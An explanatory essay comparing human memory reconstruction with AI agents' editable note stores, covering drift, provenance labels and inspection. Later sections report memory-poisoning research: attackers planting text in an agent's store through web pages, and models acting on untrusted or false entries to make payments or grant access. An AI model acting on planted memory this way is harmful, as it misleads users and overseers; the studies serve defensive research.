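# How AI agents' editable text memory differs from human memory

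## How people reconstruct memories and how AI agents keep notes

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks over many steps, using tools such as a file editor or a web browser. Many agents keep notes, which engineers call the agent's memory. When a piece of work ends, the model writes down facts that may be useful next time, and when new work begins it reads them and often edits them. The notes resemble human memory in that people's recollections also change over the years, and people act on the changed version. Psychologists have studied human memory for more than a century, while long-running agents are only a few years old, so findings about people may seem like a good way to predict how these agents will behave.

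### Encoding, storage and recall

Psychologists divide remembering into three stages. *Memory (Encoding, Storage, Retrieval)*, a module in Noba's online psychology textbook, defines encoding as the initial learning of information, storage as keeping it over time, and retrieval, or recall, as accessing it later. Each experience leaves a lasting physical change in the nervous system, which psychologists call the memory trace.

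A memory trace is a poor recording because people notice only part of what happens and convert that part into a form that makes sense to them, sometimes adding to it. Noba's module describes an experiment in which people heard the sentence "The karate champion hit the cinder block" and tended to remember that the champion broke the block. People can also add to a memory when they recall it. Someone telling the police about a bar fight may have no trace of who pushed first, but remembering that one of the men held the door open earlier that evening can tilt the account in his favor without the teller knowing it. Psychologists use the term "reconstruction" for building a recollection from traces and present beliefs. The stored material may also change over time. *Role of sparse episodic information in the progressive construction of event time* describes a recent move among researchers toward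 the view that memories pass from specific episodes to general outlines.

### Bartlett's retold story

The best-known evidence that people reconstruct memories comes from experiments Bartlett described in *Remembering* (1932). He gave people in Cambridge a Native American tale, "The War of the Ghosts", which he chose because its events do not follow in an order that British readers would expect. Participants read it twice at normal speed and wrote it out about fifteen minutes later. Bartlett then asked them for the story again after longer and longer gaps, in one case ten years.

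In the original, two young men from Egulac are hunting seals when five men in a canoe invite them to join a war party. One objects that he has no arrows. When the men tell him there are arrows in the canoe, he refuses because he might die and his relatives do not know where he is. The other goes. During the fighting he hears a warrior say "that Indian has been hit", concludes that his companions are ghosts, and does not feel sick. He goes home and tells everyone. At sunrise he falls down, something black comes out of his mouth, and he dies.

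Twenty hours after reading this, one participant produced the version on DePaul University's *War of the Ghosts* page. In it, the two men go fishing, and Egulac has become Edulac. The man who wants to go is now the one who worries about arrows, and the ghosts are now the enemy. The wound is reduced to "some one" being injured, and the young man gets home feeling none the worse. The ending is still there, including the black substance.

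Much of this was typical of the participants, more than half of whom had changed canoes into boats by their second retelling. The first retelling changed the story most and set the order and outline for the rest. After that, participants dropped details and either left out strange items or explained them. One participant decided that "Ghosts" must be the name of a clan, which made the tale easier to follow. Participants often offered interpretations like this as remarks to Bartlett at the first retelling, then put them in the story in place of the original items in later retellings.

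Bartlett proposed that people remember by starting from an attitude, a general impression such as "not English", and building an account that justifies it. They draw on a few details that stand out and on what he called a schema, an active organization of past reactions and experience. He called remembering "an imaginative reconstruction, or construction" and added that it is hardly ever exact.

That last claim goes further than Bartlett's results, as Ost and Costall point out in *Misremembering Bartlett*. One woman recalled two of the story's proper names about ten years after she first took part. Bartlett's theory also allows for accurate recall, since material that fits a person's existing schemas should persist with little change, and he had picked a story that fitted his readers' schemas badly. Ost and Costall conclude that his experiments support the more moderate claim that remembering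 is usually more schematic than people had admitted. *Why might animals remember?* also distinguishes reconstruction from unreliability.

Bartlett's basic pattern seems to be real, though for decades nobody managed to reproduce it. Bergman and Roediger (1999), in *Can Bartlett's repeated reproduction experiments be replicated?*, followed his procedure closely, testing people after fifteen minutes, after a week and, for those they could still reach, after six months. Over time, people forgot more of the story, and a growing proportion of what they wrote was distorted.

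Bartlett also had people pass the story along a line, as in the game of telephone, with each person reading the previous version and rewriting it from memory. He called this serial reproduction, and it changed the story more dramatically. In one chain, the "something black" became a black thing that rushed out of the man's mouth, then his soul, then his spirit leaving the world, and in the last version he simply died. *Bartlett revisited* compares the two methods using word lists instead of stories. The number of correct words held steady when one person repeated the recall, but fell markedly when the list passed from person to person. Related words that had never been on the list came up about as often under both methods, so they made up a growing share of the words passed down the chain.

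### The parts of an agent with text memory

A language model responds to text according to its weights, which are numbers set during training and unchanged by ordinary use. At any one time, the model can take into account only the text in its context window, which holds its standing instructions, the conversation so far, the results of its tool use, and the contents of any file it has opened. The window has a limited length, and when a long job fills it, some agents replace the working history with a summary, a step known as compaction. By default, the window's contents last only for one session, meaning one continuous stretch of work.

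Anything an agent will need after the session ends has to be saved elsewhere, and many agents use a text memory store, a set of files or database entries in ordinary language that they can read later. Anthropic's *Using agent memory*, the documentation for a service that runs agents on the company's Claude models, describes a simple version. Every session starts with a fresh context. The store appears to the agent as a folder, and the model opens and edits the files in it with the same tools it uses on any other file. A short description of the folder, added to the model's instructions at the start, points it to the notes. A single file can hold up to 100 kilobytes, or roughly 25,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models process text), and a store can hold 2,000 files. People can edit the files too, and the service records a new version at every change. The sample entry is a rule for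 programmers, "Always use tabs, not spaces", which a later update replaces with an instruction to indent by two spaces.

*Learning to Remember* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of memory methods for language models, classifies such stores as nonparametric memory because the information sits outside the model's parameters, or weights. Parametric memory puts information into the weights or the model's internal states, where it is harder to inspect and correct. The survey also distinguishes memory from a large context window. A system with memory must decide what to record, when to update it, how to handle conflicts and what to delete. Each choice involves tradeoffs. For example, an agent that records everything accumulates noise and private data, while one that records selectively can miss a rare fact that later matters.

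### One entry from first writing to revision

Suppose that a small museum uses an agent to tidy its files, and that an archivist called Ruth gives it its work. In March Ruth asks it to delete a folder of old scans. It does so, and it turns out that two photographs in the folder existed nowhere else. Before the session ends, the model writes a file:

> 3 March. Deleted the folder old_scans when Ruth asked. Two photographs in it had no other copy. Check for other copies before deleting anything.

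When the session ends, the contents of the context window are lost, and the day's work hasn't changed the model's weights. The next time the model works for Ruth, it will have only these few lines from that day, unless someone supplies the raw log, the full transcript of what the agent saw and did.

In April a new session begins, and the task is to clear out several hundred draft labels. The model opens the file, which places the March text in its context window, and it checks each draft for copies before deleting it. This takes most of an hour. Ruth complains that nobody needs copies of old drafts. The model then revises the entry by in-place rewriting, so that the new text takes the place of the old:

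> Check for other copies before deleting photographs. Ruth does not want checks on routine files.

This edit is sensible because it shortens the note and still follows Ruth's request. But it also removes the date, the accident and the reason for the rule, and it replaces "drafts" with the broader term "routine files".

In May, Ruth needs disk space and asks the agent to remove a set of interview recordings. The model reads the April text, which doesn't mention what went wrong in March. Recordings are not photographs, and the model has to judge without that information whether they count as routine files.

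On the surface, this looks much like Bartlett's material. A general phrase has replaced a particular event, in line with what mattered at the time of the retelling. Which of Bartlett's two methods it resembles more is less clear. The three sessions share one set of weights, which suggests one person retelling a story several times, but each session receives only the notes the previous one wrote, which is closer to a story passed along a line of people.

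### The comparison as an argument

People who carry findings from human memory over to agents seldom set out their reasoning in full. Written out, it has four premises.

1. Using a memory opens it to change.
2. The change follows the rememberer's present beliefs and aims.
3. The change goes unnoticed, because no earlier version survives.
4. Later values and conduct draw on the changed memory.

The conclusion is that an agent's edited memory will stabilize or change its values, much as a person's remembered past does for them. "Values" here can simply mean whatever an agent reliably protects, prefers or refuses when its instructions leave the choice open. The museum agent's caution about deleting things is a small example.

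Each premise has some support in people. According to Noba's module, retrieving information changes how a person later remembers it, though usually by helping later recall. The usual evidence that the memory trace itself can change comes from experiments on reconsolidation, in which a recalled memory becomes unstable for a time before the brain stores it again. Bartlett's main finding was that present beliefs influence recall. The participant who took the ghosts for a clan, for example, was making the story fit what a Cambridge reader could accept. Bartlett could notice changes between retellings because he had them on paper. His participants, recalling the story months later, had only their latest recollection, and nothing in it marked which parts they had supplied themselves.

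*Tracing memory suppression and transformation* summarizes influential accounts in which a person's life story limits what they take in and can later recall, so that remembering serves the continuity of identity as much as accuracy. Drawing on the developmental psychologist Robyn Fivush, Schechtman (2026) argues in *Defending the narrative self* that people become mature selves by learning to link remembered episodes into a personal history, a skill that children pick up from adults who go over the day's events with them. Schechtman does not regard reconstruction as a defect in this process. A memory that condenses several similar experiences can be a better guide to the next one than an exact copy of any single experience, and Bartlett thought literal recall "extraordinarily unimportant" in a changing world.

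Reconstructing memories can steady a person or change them. Bartlett held that repeated recall tends toward a stable form, and a person who keeps recasting the past to fit a settled view of themselves will probably become more settled in that view. Recasting the past to fit new aims could change them instead. By the same reasoning, an agent that keeps rewriting its notes to match its habits should become more set in those habits, while a run of unusual sessions could change them without anyone deciding that they should change. Researchers call this kind of gradual, unintended change drift.

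This argument is an analogy, so its premises have to hold for agents as well as for people. The premises also depend on one another. If an earlier version of the notes survives and somebody checks it, a bad change can be caught and undone before it has much effect. If the agent's behavior depends very little on the notes, a distorted entry is a clerical error and almost no evidence of the agent's values.

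### Researchers who draw the comparison, and a warning

Some researchers explicitly model agent memory on human reconstruction. Agents usually search their notes by fetching the entries most similar to the question and then reasoning about them. Ji, Li and Hooi (2026), in *Memory is Reconstructed, Not Retrieved*, contrast this with human recall, citing neuroscience on how cues reactivate traces, each of which shapes what comes to mind next. A diagram in the paper matches the steps of human recall with the parts of their own system, MRAgent. In their worked example, a similarity search returns many entries about Nate's video game tournaments but misses the relevant entry about another person, Caroline. MRAgent takes the month of July from what it has found so far, uses it as a new cue, and finds what Caroline was doing then. On two standard tests of long-term conversational memory, the method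 improved on strong existing systems by up to 23 percent.

In MRAgent, only the search is reconstructive. At each step, the model chooses which entries to follow up and which to set aside, without changing the entries themselves. Ji and colleagues therefore borrow the idea that recall assembles an answer from pieces. Their design does not use the claim that recall alters the pieces, which the four-premise argument relies on.

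Han and colleagues are warier of the analogy. Their survey uses the vocabulary of human memory throughout because it helps designers ask whether an item is an event, a fact, a temporary task state or a reusable procedure, and they think many failures come from lumping these together. But they list a "risk of over-analogy" for each borrowed concept. For episodic memory, the memory of particular events, the risk is forgetting that an agent's retrieved episodes are "engineered records, not human recollections". Deleting or compressing an entry is a policy that somebody chose, and they reject equating it directly with what the brain does in sleep. They also say that talk of updating a memory in response to surprise can hide the need for explicit checks, logs and a way to roll changes back.

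The survey offers these cautions to designers and reports no experiment that tests them. The cautions also don't rule out the argument's conclusion. Han and colleagues list the risk that stored procedures may carry unsafe habits into later tasks if nobody validates them, so they accept that a bad note can lead to bad conduct. They object to treating agent memory's resemblance to human memory as evidence that the two work in the same way.

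## What happens to a memory when it is used

The best evidence that using a memory opens it to change comes from research on reconsolidation, the idea that recalling an old memory makes it fragile again. Neuroscientists long held that a memory is fragile only while it is new, and that it stays fixed once the brain has stabilized it within a limited period, a process they called consolidation. A few experiments in the 1960s suggested otherwise, but reconsolidation became a prominent idea only after an experiment on rats in 2000.

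### A fear memory in rats

Nader, Schafe and LeDoux (2000), in *Fear memories require protein synthesis in the amygdala for reconsolidation after retrieval*, taught rats to fear a tone by pairing it with shocks to the feet. The next day they played the tone again to some of the rats as a reminder. These rats froze, a sign that they remembered. Shortly afterwards the researchers infused anisomycin into the amygdala, a part of the brain that stores learned fear. Anisomycin stops cells from making new proteins, which neurons need to stabilize a new memory. On a later test, rats that had received both the reminder and the drug froze less at the tone than rats that had received the reminder and a harmless injection.

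Several comparisons helped rule out simpler explanations. Rats that got the drug without hearing the reminder tone kept their fear, so the drug did not destroy stored memories by itself. Infusing it six hours after the reminder had no effect, which suggests that the memory was no longer fragile by then. The drug worked just as well when the reminder came 14 days after training, so the memory was not just too new to be stable. Nader and colleagues concluded that recall makes a stored memory unstable again, and that the brain has to make new proteins to store it again.

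### New objects in an old list

In *Reconsolidation of episodic memories*, Hupbach, Gomez and colleagues (2007) looked for the same process in people's memories of events. On a Monday, 36 students learned a list of 20 objects, such as a balloon, a sock and a teabag, which an experimenter took out of a bag one at a time and put in a blue basket. The students went through the list until they could recall 17 objects or had made four attempts.

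On Wednesday, 12 of the students returned to the same experimenter, who showed them the empty basket and asked, "Do you remember this basket and what we did with it?" They could describe the procedure, but the experimenter stopped anyone who began to name the objects. The students then learned a second list of 20 objects. Another 12 learned the second list in a different room, with a different experimenter and no reminder, and the remaining 12 did not come in that day. On Friday, all 36 students tried to recall Monday's list.

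Nadel (2020), who helped run this experiment, reports in *What Is a Memory That It Can Be Changed?* that the reminded students wrongly included 23.8 percent of Wednesday's objects, or nearly five, when recalling Monday's list. The rate was 4.9 percent among students who had no reminder and 0.5 percent among those who had never seen Wednesday's list. The reminded students also recalled fewer of Monday's own objects (36 percent against 45 percent), but with groups of 12 this difference was not statistically significant. The clear effect was therefore an addition to the memory, whereas the rats had shown a loss.

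Two further experiments tested what kind of addition it was. When students tried to recall Monday's list on Wednesday, right after learning the second list, they included very few objects from the second list, with or without a reminder. Hupbach and colleagues took this as a sign that the brain needs time to store the altered memory. When students who had been reminded tried to recall the second list on Friday, they included only about one object from Monday's list. If they had merely been confusing the two lists, they should have made mistakes in both directions.

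### Failed replications and unclear conditions

Parks, Mohawk and colleagues (2022), in *The time window of reconsolidation*, repeated the main experiment and the same-day test with 22 people in each group and got the same pattern. They see this as support for reconsolidation but also discuss a simpler explanation, that people who have just learned the second list can reject its objects because they remember studying them that day. This is harder two days later, so the mistakes could appear without any slow change in storage. Kiley and Parks (2022), in *Mechanisms of Memory Updating*, found that new material entered the old memory only when people's mood was the same in every session, which the theory of reconsolidation does not predict.

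Other attempts have failed. In *Lack of drug-induced post-retrieval amnesia for auditory fear memories in rats*, Luyten, Schnell and colleagues (2021) gave drugs to rats that had just recalled their fear of a tone. The fear survived in all seven experiments, which used enough animals to detect a real effect. The researchers did not deliver the drugs directly into the amygdala, so this was not an exact repeat of the experiment from 2000. But *Mapping memory at scale*, a review from July 2026, cites earlier work in which a drug given to the whole body did weaken fears of this kind. A systematic review of related rodent studies, *Reactivation-Dependent Amnesia for Contextual Fear Memories*, found signs of publication bias, meaning that successful experiments were published more often than failures. This bias would make the effect look larger and more reliable than it is.

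The human evidence has similar problems. In one of the studies that Hupbach and colleagues built on, people learned to tap a sequence with their fingers. Rehearsing the sequence just before learning a new one made them less accurate at the old one the next day. *Modification of episodic memories by novel learning* reports that Hardwicke and colleagues tried seven times to find this impairment and never did. The paper also reports its own failed replication of a different experiment. In another well-known study, people saw a reminder of a learned fear ten minutes before extinction, a procedure in which the feared signal appears repeatedly without a shock until the fear fades. The reminder seemed to keep the fear from coming back. *A systematic review of spontaneous recovery in human fear conditioning* reports that only a minority of later studies have reproduced this result. In one failed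 replication with 244 participants, the fear returned whether or not people had seen the reminder.

Defenders of reconsolidation can reply that recall makes a memory unstable only under certain conditions. In Nadel's account, the main one is prediction error, the mismatch between what a recalled memory leads someone to expect and what then happens. Only a moderate mismatch changes the old memory, and strong memories may resist even that. If the mismatch is too small, nothing needs updating, and if it is too large, the brain stores the new experience as a separate memory. In line with this, *Differential Left Hippocampal Activation during Retrieval with Different Types of Reminders* found that unpredictable reminders made memories unstable while predictable ones did not. Emotion may matter too. In *New Episodic Learning Interferes with the Reconsolidation of Autobiographical Memories*, Schwabe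 and Wolf (2009) had people memorize a story just after recalling events from their own lives. A week later, their memory was worse for the neutral events but not for the emotional ones.

These conditions are plausible, but researchers can't yet use them to predict the result of an experiment. Stemerding, Stibbe and colleagues (2022), in *Demarcating the boundary conditions of memory reconsolidation*, tried to repeat their own laboratory's finding that a single prediction error opens a fear memory to change. They found no such effect, but caution that the result is hard to interpret. Unless researchers specify the conditions beforehand, they can blame any failed replication on an unmet one. Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2021), in *Is Reconsolidation a General Property of Memory?*, describe continuing disagreement over whether old memories, or memories of facts and events, reconsolidate at all.

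So even for people, the first premise is too strong. Recall can open some memories to change, but nobody can yet specify well when this happens. Nadel also mentions an unpublished result that fits poorly with the premise. When people fully recalled the first list, instead of being reminded of it in passing, the new objects did not get into their memory of it.

### Lost memories and unreachable ones

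Researchers also disagree about what happens to the memory trace when the treatment does work. A rat that no longer freezes may have lost the trace, or may still have it but be unable to retrieve it.

Several experiments favor the second possibility. In *Rescue of long-term memory after reconsolidation blockade*, giving rats anisomycin after recall reduced their fear of a place, but a single reminder shock later brought the fear back. Other researchers have restored lost memories by giving animals the same drug again shortly before the test. *Rehebbilitating Memory* explains this by state-dependency, in which the animal stores its internal state under the drug as part of the memory and recalls the memory more easily when it is in that state again. The researchers who used the reminder shock think their result rules this explanation out. They propose instead that recall normally sets off a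 process that works against extinction, and that anisomycin blocks this process. Extinction suppresses a fear for a time without erasing it, so under this explanation too, the original trace survived and the fear could return.

Similar evidence exists for new memories. *What is memory?* describes mice that received a protein-blocking drug soon after learning and behaved as if they had forgotten. The cells active during learning were still preferentially connected to one another, and when researchers stimulated some of them with light, activity spread much as it did in mice that remembered.

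The comparison with agents depends on how this dispute is resolved. If recall followed by a drug destroys or rewrites the trace, the nearest equivalent is an agent overwriting a note. If the trace survives but can't be reached, the nearest equivalent is an unaltered note in the store that the agent's search fails to return.

### Opening a text file

A model can read a note any number of times without changing the file. To change it, the model must issue a separate command that contains the new text, and that command appears in the raw log.

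In the theory of reconsolidation, as Nadel describes it, memories of events cannot change unless something reactivates them. Reading a text file is neither necessary nor sufficient to change it. Ruth could correct the museum agent's note while no session is running, and the agent could consult the note every day for a year without changing it. The file also does not become easier to edit for a few hours after someone opens it, or when its contents turn out to be surprising.

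In practice, an agent often rewrites a note soon after reading it. In April, the museum agent read its note about deletions, annoyed Ruth by following it, and rewrote it in the same session. This looks much like reconsolidation, including the mismatch between what the note recommended and what Ruth wanted. But the model could have finished the session without changing the file, and the March text would still have been there in May.

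### A changed record and a changed reading

People who defend the comparison with human memory reasonably answer that an agent also reconstructs a memory when it reads a note. The text stays fixed, but the model has to interpret it again in every session, using whatever else is in its context window, and the agent's behavior depends on that interpretation.

The practical meaning of a stored line can change with the situation, even when its text stays the same. For example, the museum agent's April note includes the line "Ruth does not want checks on routine files." If Ruth asks the agent to delete the interview recordings and mentions that the museum still has the original tapes, a model could reasonably count the recordings as routine and delete them. If she makes the same request but mentions that a flood destroyed the tapes, the model should probably check with her first, because nobody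 would call the only copies routine.

A changed record is a difference in the stored text. A changed reading is a difference in how the model interprets or acts on the same text because something else in the context window is different. An experimenter can tell them apart by running the model again with the earlier request and the present note, several times because model output is usually partly random. If the earlier behavior comes back, only the reading had changed. If the record has changed, the earlier request will not bring back what the edit removed. For instance, no wording of Ruth's request in May would restore the April note's mention of the loss of the two photographs.

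A model that misreads an accurate note can still delete the wrong files, but misreadings do not accumulate by themselves. When the session ends, the interpretation disappears with the rest of the context window, and the next session starts from the same text. Human memory may not reset this way. Hupbach and colleagues favor multiple trace theory, which holds that reactivating a memory creates a new version of it, so people store a memory again each time they recall it. An agent's interpretation lasts only if the model writes it down, as the museum agent did in April with "routine files".

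The same distinction helps clarify the dispute about people. If reconsolidation explains the results of Hupbach and colleagues, the students' record of Monday's list had changed by Friday. Another explanation is that the reminded students had learned both lists in similar surroundings, and cues from those surroundings brought back objects from both during Friday's test. In that case, the record could have been intact and only the reading of it different. Psychologists find the question hard to settle because they can't look at the stored list directly.

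### MemHarness and reinterpreted advice

Wu, Fu and colleagues (2026) built MemHarness, a system that adapts stored advice to the current situation. They argue that most agents replay their notes word for word even when the situation has changed, whereas people adapt what they remember to the present. Each entry in MemHarness holds brief advice and a description of the situation it came from. When the agent is unsure what to do, it can search for up to three relevant entries. The model compares the old situation with the current one and writes brief guidance for the present step, or rejects the advice if it doesn't apply. It then chooses an action.

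In one example from Wu and colleagues, an agent has to find a mug, heat it and put it in a coffee machine. Its stored advice is to try open surfaces, such as countertops, if several cabinets and drawers have turned up no mug. When the agent opened a drawer and found it empty, it accepted the advice and moved on to the countertops. When the researchers edited the scene so that the drawer contained a mug, the agent rejected the same advice and picked up the mug.

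Using a stored entry does not change its text. The guidance goes into the context window to help choose the next action, and no step in the method writes it back to the entry. Use does affect whether the system keeps the entry. MemHarness counts how often it has retrieved each entry and how often success followed, and scores the entry as (successes + 1) / (uses + 2). It can delete an entry that has at least three uses and a score below 0.3. An entry with three uses and no successes scores 0.2, so MemHarness can delete it, while an entry with one success in three uses scores 0.4 and stays.

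Wu and colleagues trained a fairly small model to do this by rewarding it for completed tasks. It succeeded on 85.2 percent of tasks in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, and 75.6 percent in WebShop, a simulated online store. When the same trained model got its stored advice without the rewriting step, it did worse in ALFWorld than with no memory (79.6 against 83.0 percent) and only slightly better in WebShop (74.6 against 73.6 percent).

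Although a model can reinterpret a note each time it reads it, the tested model was less sensitive to context than the mug example suggests. Wu and colleagues took 1,000 ALFWorld situations in which a retrieved entry was useful and had another model change one fact in each so that the advice no longer fitted. The tested model's rejection rate rose only from 0.6 to 6.4 percent, and it passed the advice on unchanged in 37.3 percent of the altered situations.

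### REALM and its changing links

The REALM system uses the word "reconsolidation" for one of its steps. In *Retrieval-Driven Memory Reconsolidation for Long-Term LLM Agents*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2026) observe that most agents update their memory only when new information arrives. They cite the rat experiment by Nader and colleagues as a reason to update it after retrieval as well.

REALM stores memories as a network. Each node describes a person or thing, an event, a longer episode or a fact, and includes the source text. Links between nodes record relations, such as one event causing another, and have weights between 0 and 1. To answer a question, the system finds a few promising nodes and follows their links to others. At each step it scores a new node mainly by how well the link's description matches the question (60 percent) and by the link's weight (40 percent), and it lowers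 the score of nodes from the wrong period.

After answering, the model reviews the entries it retrieved and decides which links to add, strengthen or weaken. It attaches a confidence, *c*, between 0 and 1 to each decision. If *w* is the link's present weight and *m* is the lowest weight the system allows, the new weights are:

- for a strengthened link, *w* + *c*(1 − *w*)
- for a weakened link, *w* − *c*(*w* − *m*)
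- for a new link, 0.8*c*, or *m* if that is higher

Suppose a link has a weight of 0.6, the minimum is 0.1, and the model's confidence is 0.5. Strengthening the link raises its weight to 0.8, and strengthening it again raises the weight only to 0.9, because each change covers half of the remaining distance to 1. Weakening the link from 0.6 would instead lower its weight to 0.35, halfway to the minimum.

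None of this alters the entries. The instructions for this step include "Do not delete edges or modify node content", where edges are the links. This differs from reconsolidation in the brain, though they may both involve changes to connections. Nadel describes a memory of an event as a set of linkages among neurons. Those connections hold the content of the memory, so changing them can change what the person remembers. REALM stores the content in the text of the nodes. Changing the links affects which entries the search finds and which others enter the context window with them, so the model may read an entry differently even though its wording is the same.

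The step improves performance modestly. Song and colleagues tested REALM on LoCoMo and LongMemEval, two sets of questions about long conversations. GPT-4o-mini both answered the questions and graded the answers.

| | LoCoMo | LongMemEval |
|---|---|---|
| REALM | 75.97% | 65.11% |
| REALM without reconsolidation | 73.96% | 62.98% |
| Best competing system | 68.80% | 63.80% |

Most of REALM's lead on LoCoMo comes from parts of its design other than the reconsolidation step. On LongMemEval, REALM would have fallen slightly behind the best competitor without that step. But LongMemEval has only one question for each conversation history, so the links have no chance to adapt. Song and colleagues therefore had models write one to six practice questions for each history, using the sessions that contained the answer to the real question. This may have inflated the result, since the practice strengthened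 links in the part of the network that the test would use.

### Systems that rewrite old entries

Some systems do change old entries, and Song and colleagues describe two of them for comparison. Mem0 extracts facts from each new exchange. For each fact, it looks up the most similar existing memories, and a model decides whether to add the fact, update an old memory, delete one or do nothing. In A-Mem, each entry is a note with keywords, tags and a short description of its context. When a new note arrives, the system finds the most similar old notes, and a model revises their keywords, tags and descriptions to reflect it.

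Song and colleagues do not call this reconsolidation in either system, but it resembles the blue-basket experiment more than anything in REALM's reconsolidation step does. In both cases, an old memory comes back just as new material arrives, and some of that material ends up in it. The first premise is roughly true of agents built this way, although the change takes effect at once and happens only because a designer linked looking up an entry to editing it.

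REALM has a similar step for incoming information, separate from the one it calls reconsolidation, in which the model may merge a new item into an existing entry. It may do so only if both concern the same thing and the new item adds detail or a minor correction, not a contradiction or a change over time. When in doubt, the model is instructed to create a new entry, because a mistaken merge could permanently destroy information.

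## What an inspector can and cannot learn from the store

Ruth can open the museum agent's notes and read them, which nobody can do with another person's memory. It is tempting to conclude that reading the notes will show her what the agent remembers and how it will behave. Whether it does depends on four properties:

- A store is explicit if its content is in words.
- It is inspectable if someone other than the agent can read it.
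- It is complete if it holds everything the agent carries from one session to the next.
- It is faithful if the agent acts on its content.

A store can have each of these properties without having the next. *From Storage to Experience* (2026), a survey of agent memory, calls experience "explicit" when it is in a form that people can read and edit. But an inspector can't use explicit notes without access to them. If the museum rented its agent from a company that kept the notes on its own servers and offered no way to view them, Ruth couldn't read the March entry even though it was in plain English.

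An inspector who reads every note in a store may still miss other things the agent keeps. Ruth could check the whole folder without learning that the agent also has a saved password for the backup drive. *Always-On Agents* (2026) counts credentials and permissions as part of what such agents carry forward, and argues that treating them separately from memory causes failures. The notes may also be spread across several stores, since Anthropic lets developers attach up to eight to one session.

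A complete store can also be a poor guide to behavior. Suppose the only thing carried over is a file telling the agent to ask Ruth before deleting recordings. The agent might still delete them without asking.

### How people judge where a memory came from

People can't inspect their own memory traces either. They have to judge a memory's source by what it is like to remember it, which psychologists call source monitoring. The encyclopedia entry *Source Monitoring* gives the example of someone deciding whether they took their medication or only thought about taking it.

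The standard account of how people judge where a memory came from is *Source Monitoring* (Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay, 1993). In this account, people infer the source from the memory's qualities, because a memory does not normally come with a label that names its source. *The AI Memory Gap* (2025) lists these qualities as perceptual detail, time and place, associated feelings, and traces of the thinking that produced the memory. Someone who took a pill may remember the taste of the water, while someone who only planned to take it may remember more of the planning. Most of these judgments are quick, but people can also reason more slowly, for example by recalling that they were out of the house at the time.

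People make more mistakes about where information came from when two sources feel alike. *The AI Memory Gap* describes an experiment by Landau and Marsh in which participants alternated between solving word puzzles and copying material from the experimenter. They later misattributed a large share of the material.

### Labels on an agent's entries

A text store can label each memory with its source, a label that human memory lacks. According to Anthropic's product announcement *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, developers get a log that shows which agent and session a memory came from. *Eywa* (2026) describes a system that keeps the original text of each conversation, along with the speaker's role, the user, the time and the session. The system never rewrites this text, and it links each fact it derives to the source text. An inspector can follow such a link to the original words,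 which a person can't do with a recollection.

An entry without labels, however, gives its reader less to go on than a human recollection does. For example, the museum agent's line about routine files doesn't show whether Ruth said this or the model inferred it from her complaint. A person who had been there might remember Ruth's annoyance and the draft labels on the screen, and realize that she had only been talking about drafts, but the model has only the sentence. A log of the session in which the line was written would help Ruth, but it would help the model only if the designer gave the model access to it.

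Models can also have trouble telling whether they produced a piece of text when they have more information than an old note provides. Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026), in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, gave six models from the Gemma and Llama families a task psychologists use with people. The model either read a pair of words or read one word and made up the second, then had to say which had happened. When the question came right after each pair, all six recognized their own words every time, because the words were still in the context window. When the questions came after a whole list of pairs, average accuracy was 48 percent for the models' own words and 66 percent for words they had been given, where guessing would score 50 percent. People usually do well above chance on similar tasks, though the studies differ too much for an exact comparison. Newer models may do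 better, but even the delayed questions came in the same conversation as the words, whereas a model reading an old note has no access to the conversation that produced it.

Missing labels can also create a security problem. Anthropic warns that if an agent handles untrusted material, such as web pages, an attacker may be able to get malicious text into its store, and later sessions would read it as trusted memory. The company recommends making a store read-only if the agent does not need to change it.

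How well labels work depends on the model. Motwani (2026), in *Ask, Forget, Repair*, simulated an office assistant whose memory entries carried labels showing whether they came from the user or from an outside document. When six current models could see both a trusted and an untrusted entry and used one of them, they chose the trusted one in all 990 cases. When only an untrusted entry was available for a consequential action such as a payment, three models never used it, but Llama 4 Maverick used it in 347 of 349 cases. Labels also let the system repair the store by removing every entry that came from a bad document. Without labels, most of the bad entries stayed because nothing recorded their source.

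Labels also caused a problem when the system merged a user's own statement with an outside note. The combined entry took the lower of the two trust levels, so cautious models prompted users again for details they had already given.

The wording of an entry can matter more than its stated source. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) gave two memory products, mem0 and LangMem, tentative remarks that an employee called Alice had become an administrator. Both always stored the claim as fact. Kwon points out that a developer auditing the store could not tell that the entry had begun as hearsay.

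Kwon then had five models decide on access requests, with different versions of the false claim in memory. When the entry stated flatly that Alice was an administrator, every model wrongly granted 81 percent of the requests. Attributing the claim to a user made a large difference to only one model, which granted 47 percent. When the entry called the claim a rumor, four of the five models granted none. Source may have mattered much less than in Motwani's tests because Kwon's models were older and a phrase such as "a user states" is a weaker signal than an explicit label of trust. In a follow-up, Kwon gave three of the models a reliable staff directory they could check, and they wrongly granted no requests.

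A wrong date on a note can be worse than no date. In *The Memory Trust Gap*, Hu and Ramachandran (2026) gave four small Qwen3 models an outdated note alongside correct, current information. The two larger models ignored the note when it was plainly old. When the researchers made it look newer and otherwise more plausible, these two models followed it 93 and 100 percent of the time, more often than the two smaller models did.

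Even an accurate label shows only where an entry came from, not whether it is still current. *TRACE* (2026) gives the example of a booking confirmation, which remains authentic and traceable after someone cancels the booking. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026) similarly notes that an entry's link to its source stays correct after a newer record replaces that source.

### Whether agents act on their notes

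Anthropic's service records each time an agent opens a file in its store, so an inspector can confirm that a note reached the context window. To find out whether the note affected the agent's behavior, the inspector has to rerun the same task with the note changed or removed.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, altered the experience that memory systems gave to agents, testing four systems and 13 models. Most of the systems gave the agent both transcripts of successful past attempts (raw experience) and general lessons drawn from past attempts (condensed experience). The researchers shuffled the steps in the transcripts or substituted transcripts of unrelated tasks. They also garbled the lessons, swapped them for irrelevant ones, or replaced them with strings of symbols.

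The agents depended far more on the transcripts than on the lessons. In one test, Qwen3-235B completed 78.4 percent of ALFWorld's household chores. With irrelevant transcripts, its success rate fell to 47.8 percent, but with symbols in place of the lessons it was still 77.6 percent. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed the same pattern.

Zhao and colleagues also tested ReasoningBank, which stores lessons but no transcripts, and the agents still seemed to make little use of the lessons' content. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, removing the lessons made the agent less successful at tasks on websites, but replacing them with irrelevant text or symbols did little or no harm. Gemini 3 Pro was also fairly insensitive to what the lessons contained. Some of the benefit apparently came from having a block of guidance in the context window, whatever was in it.

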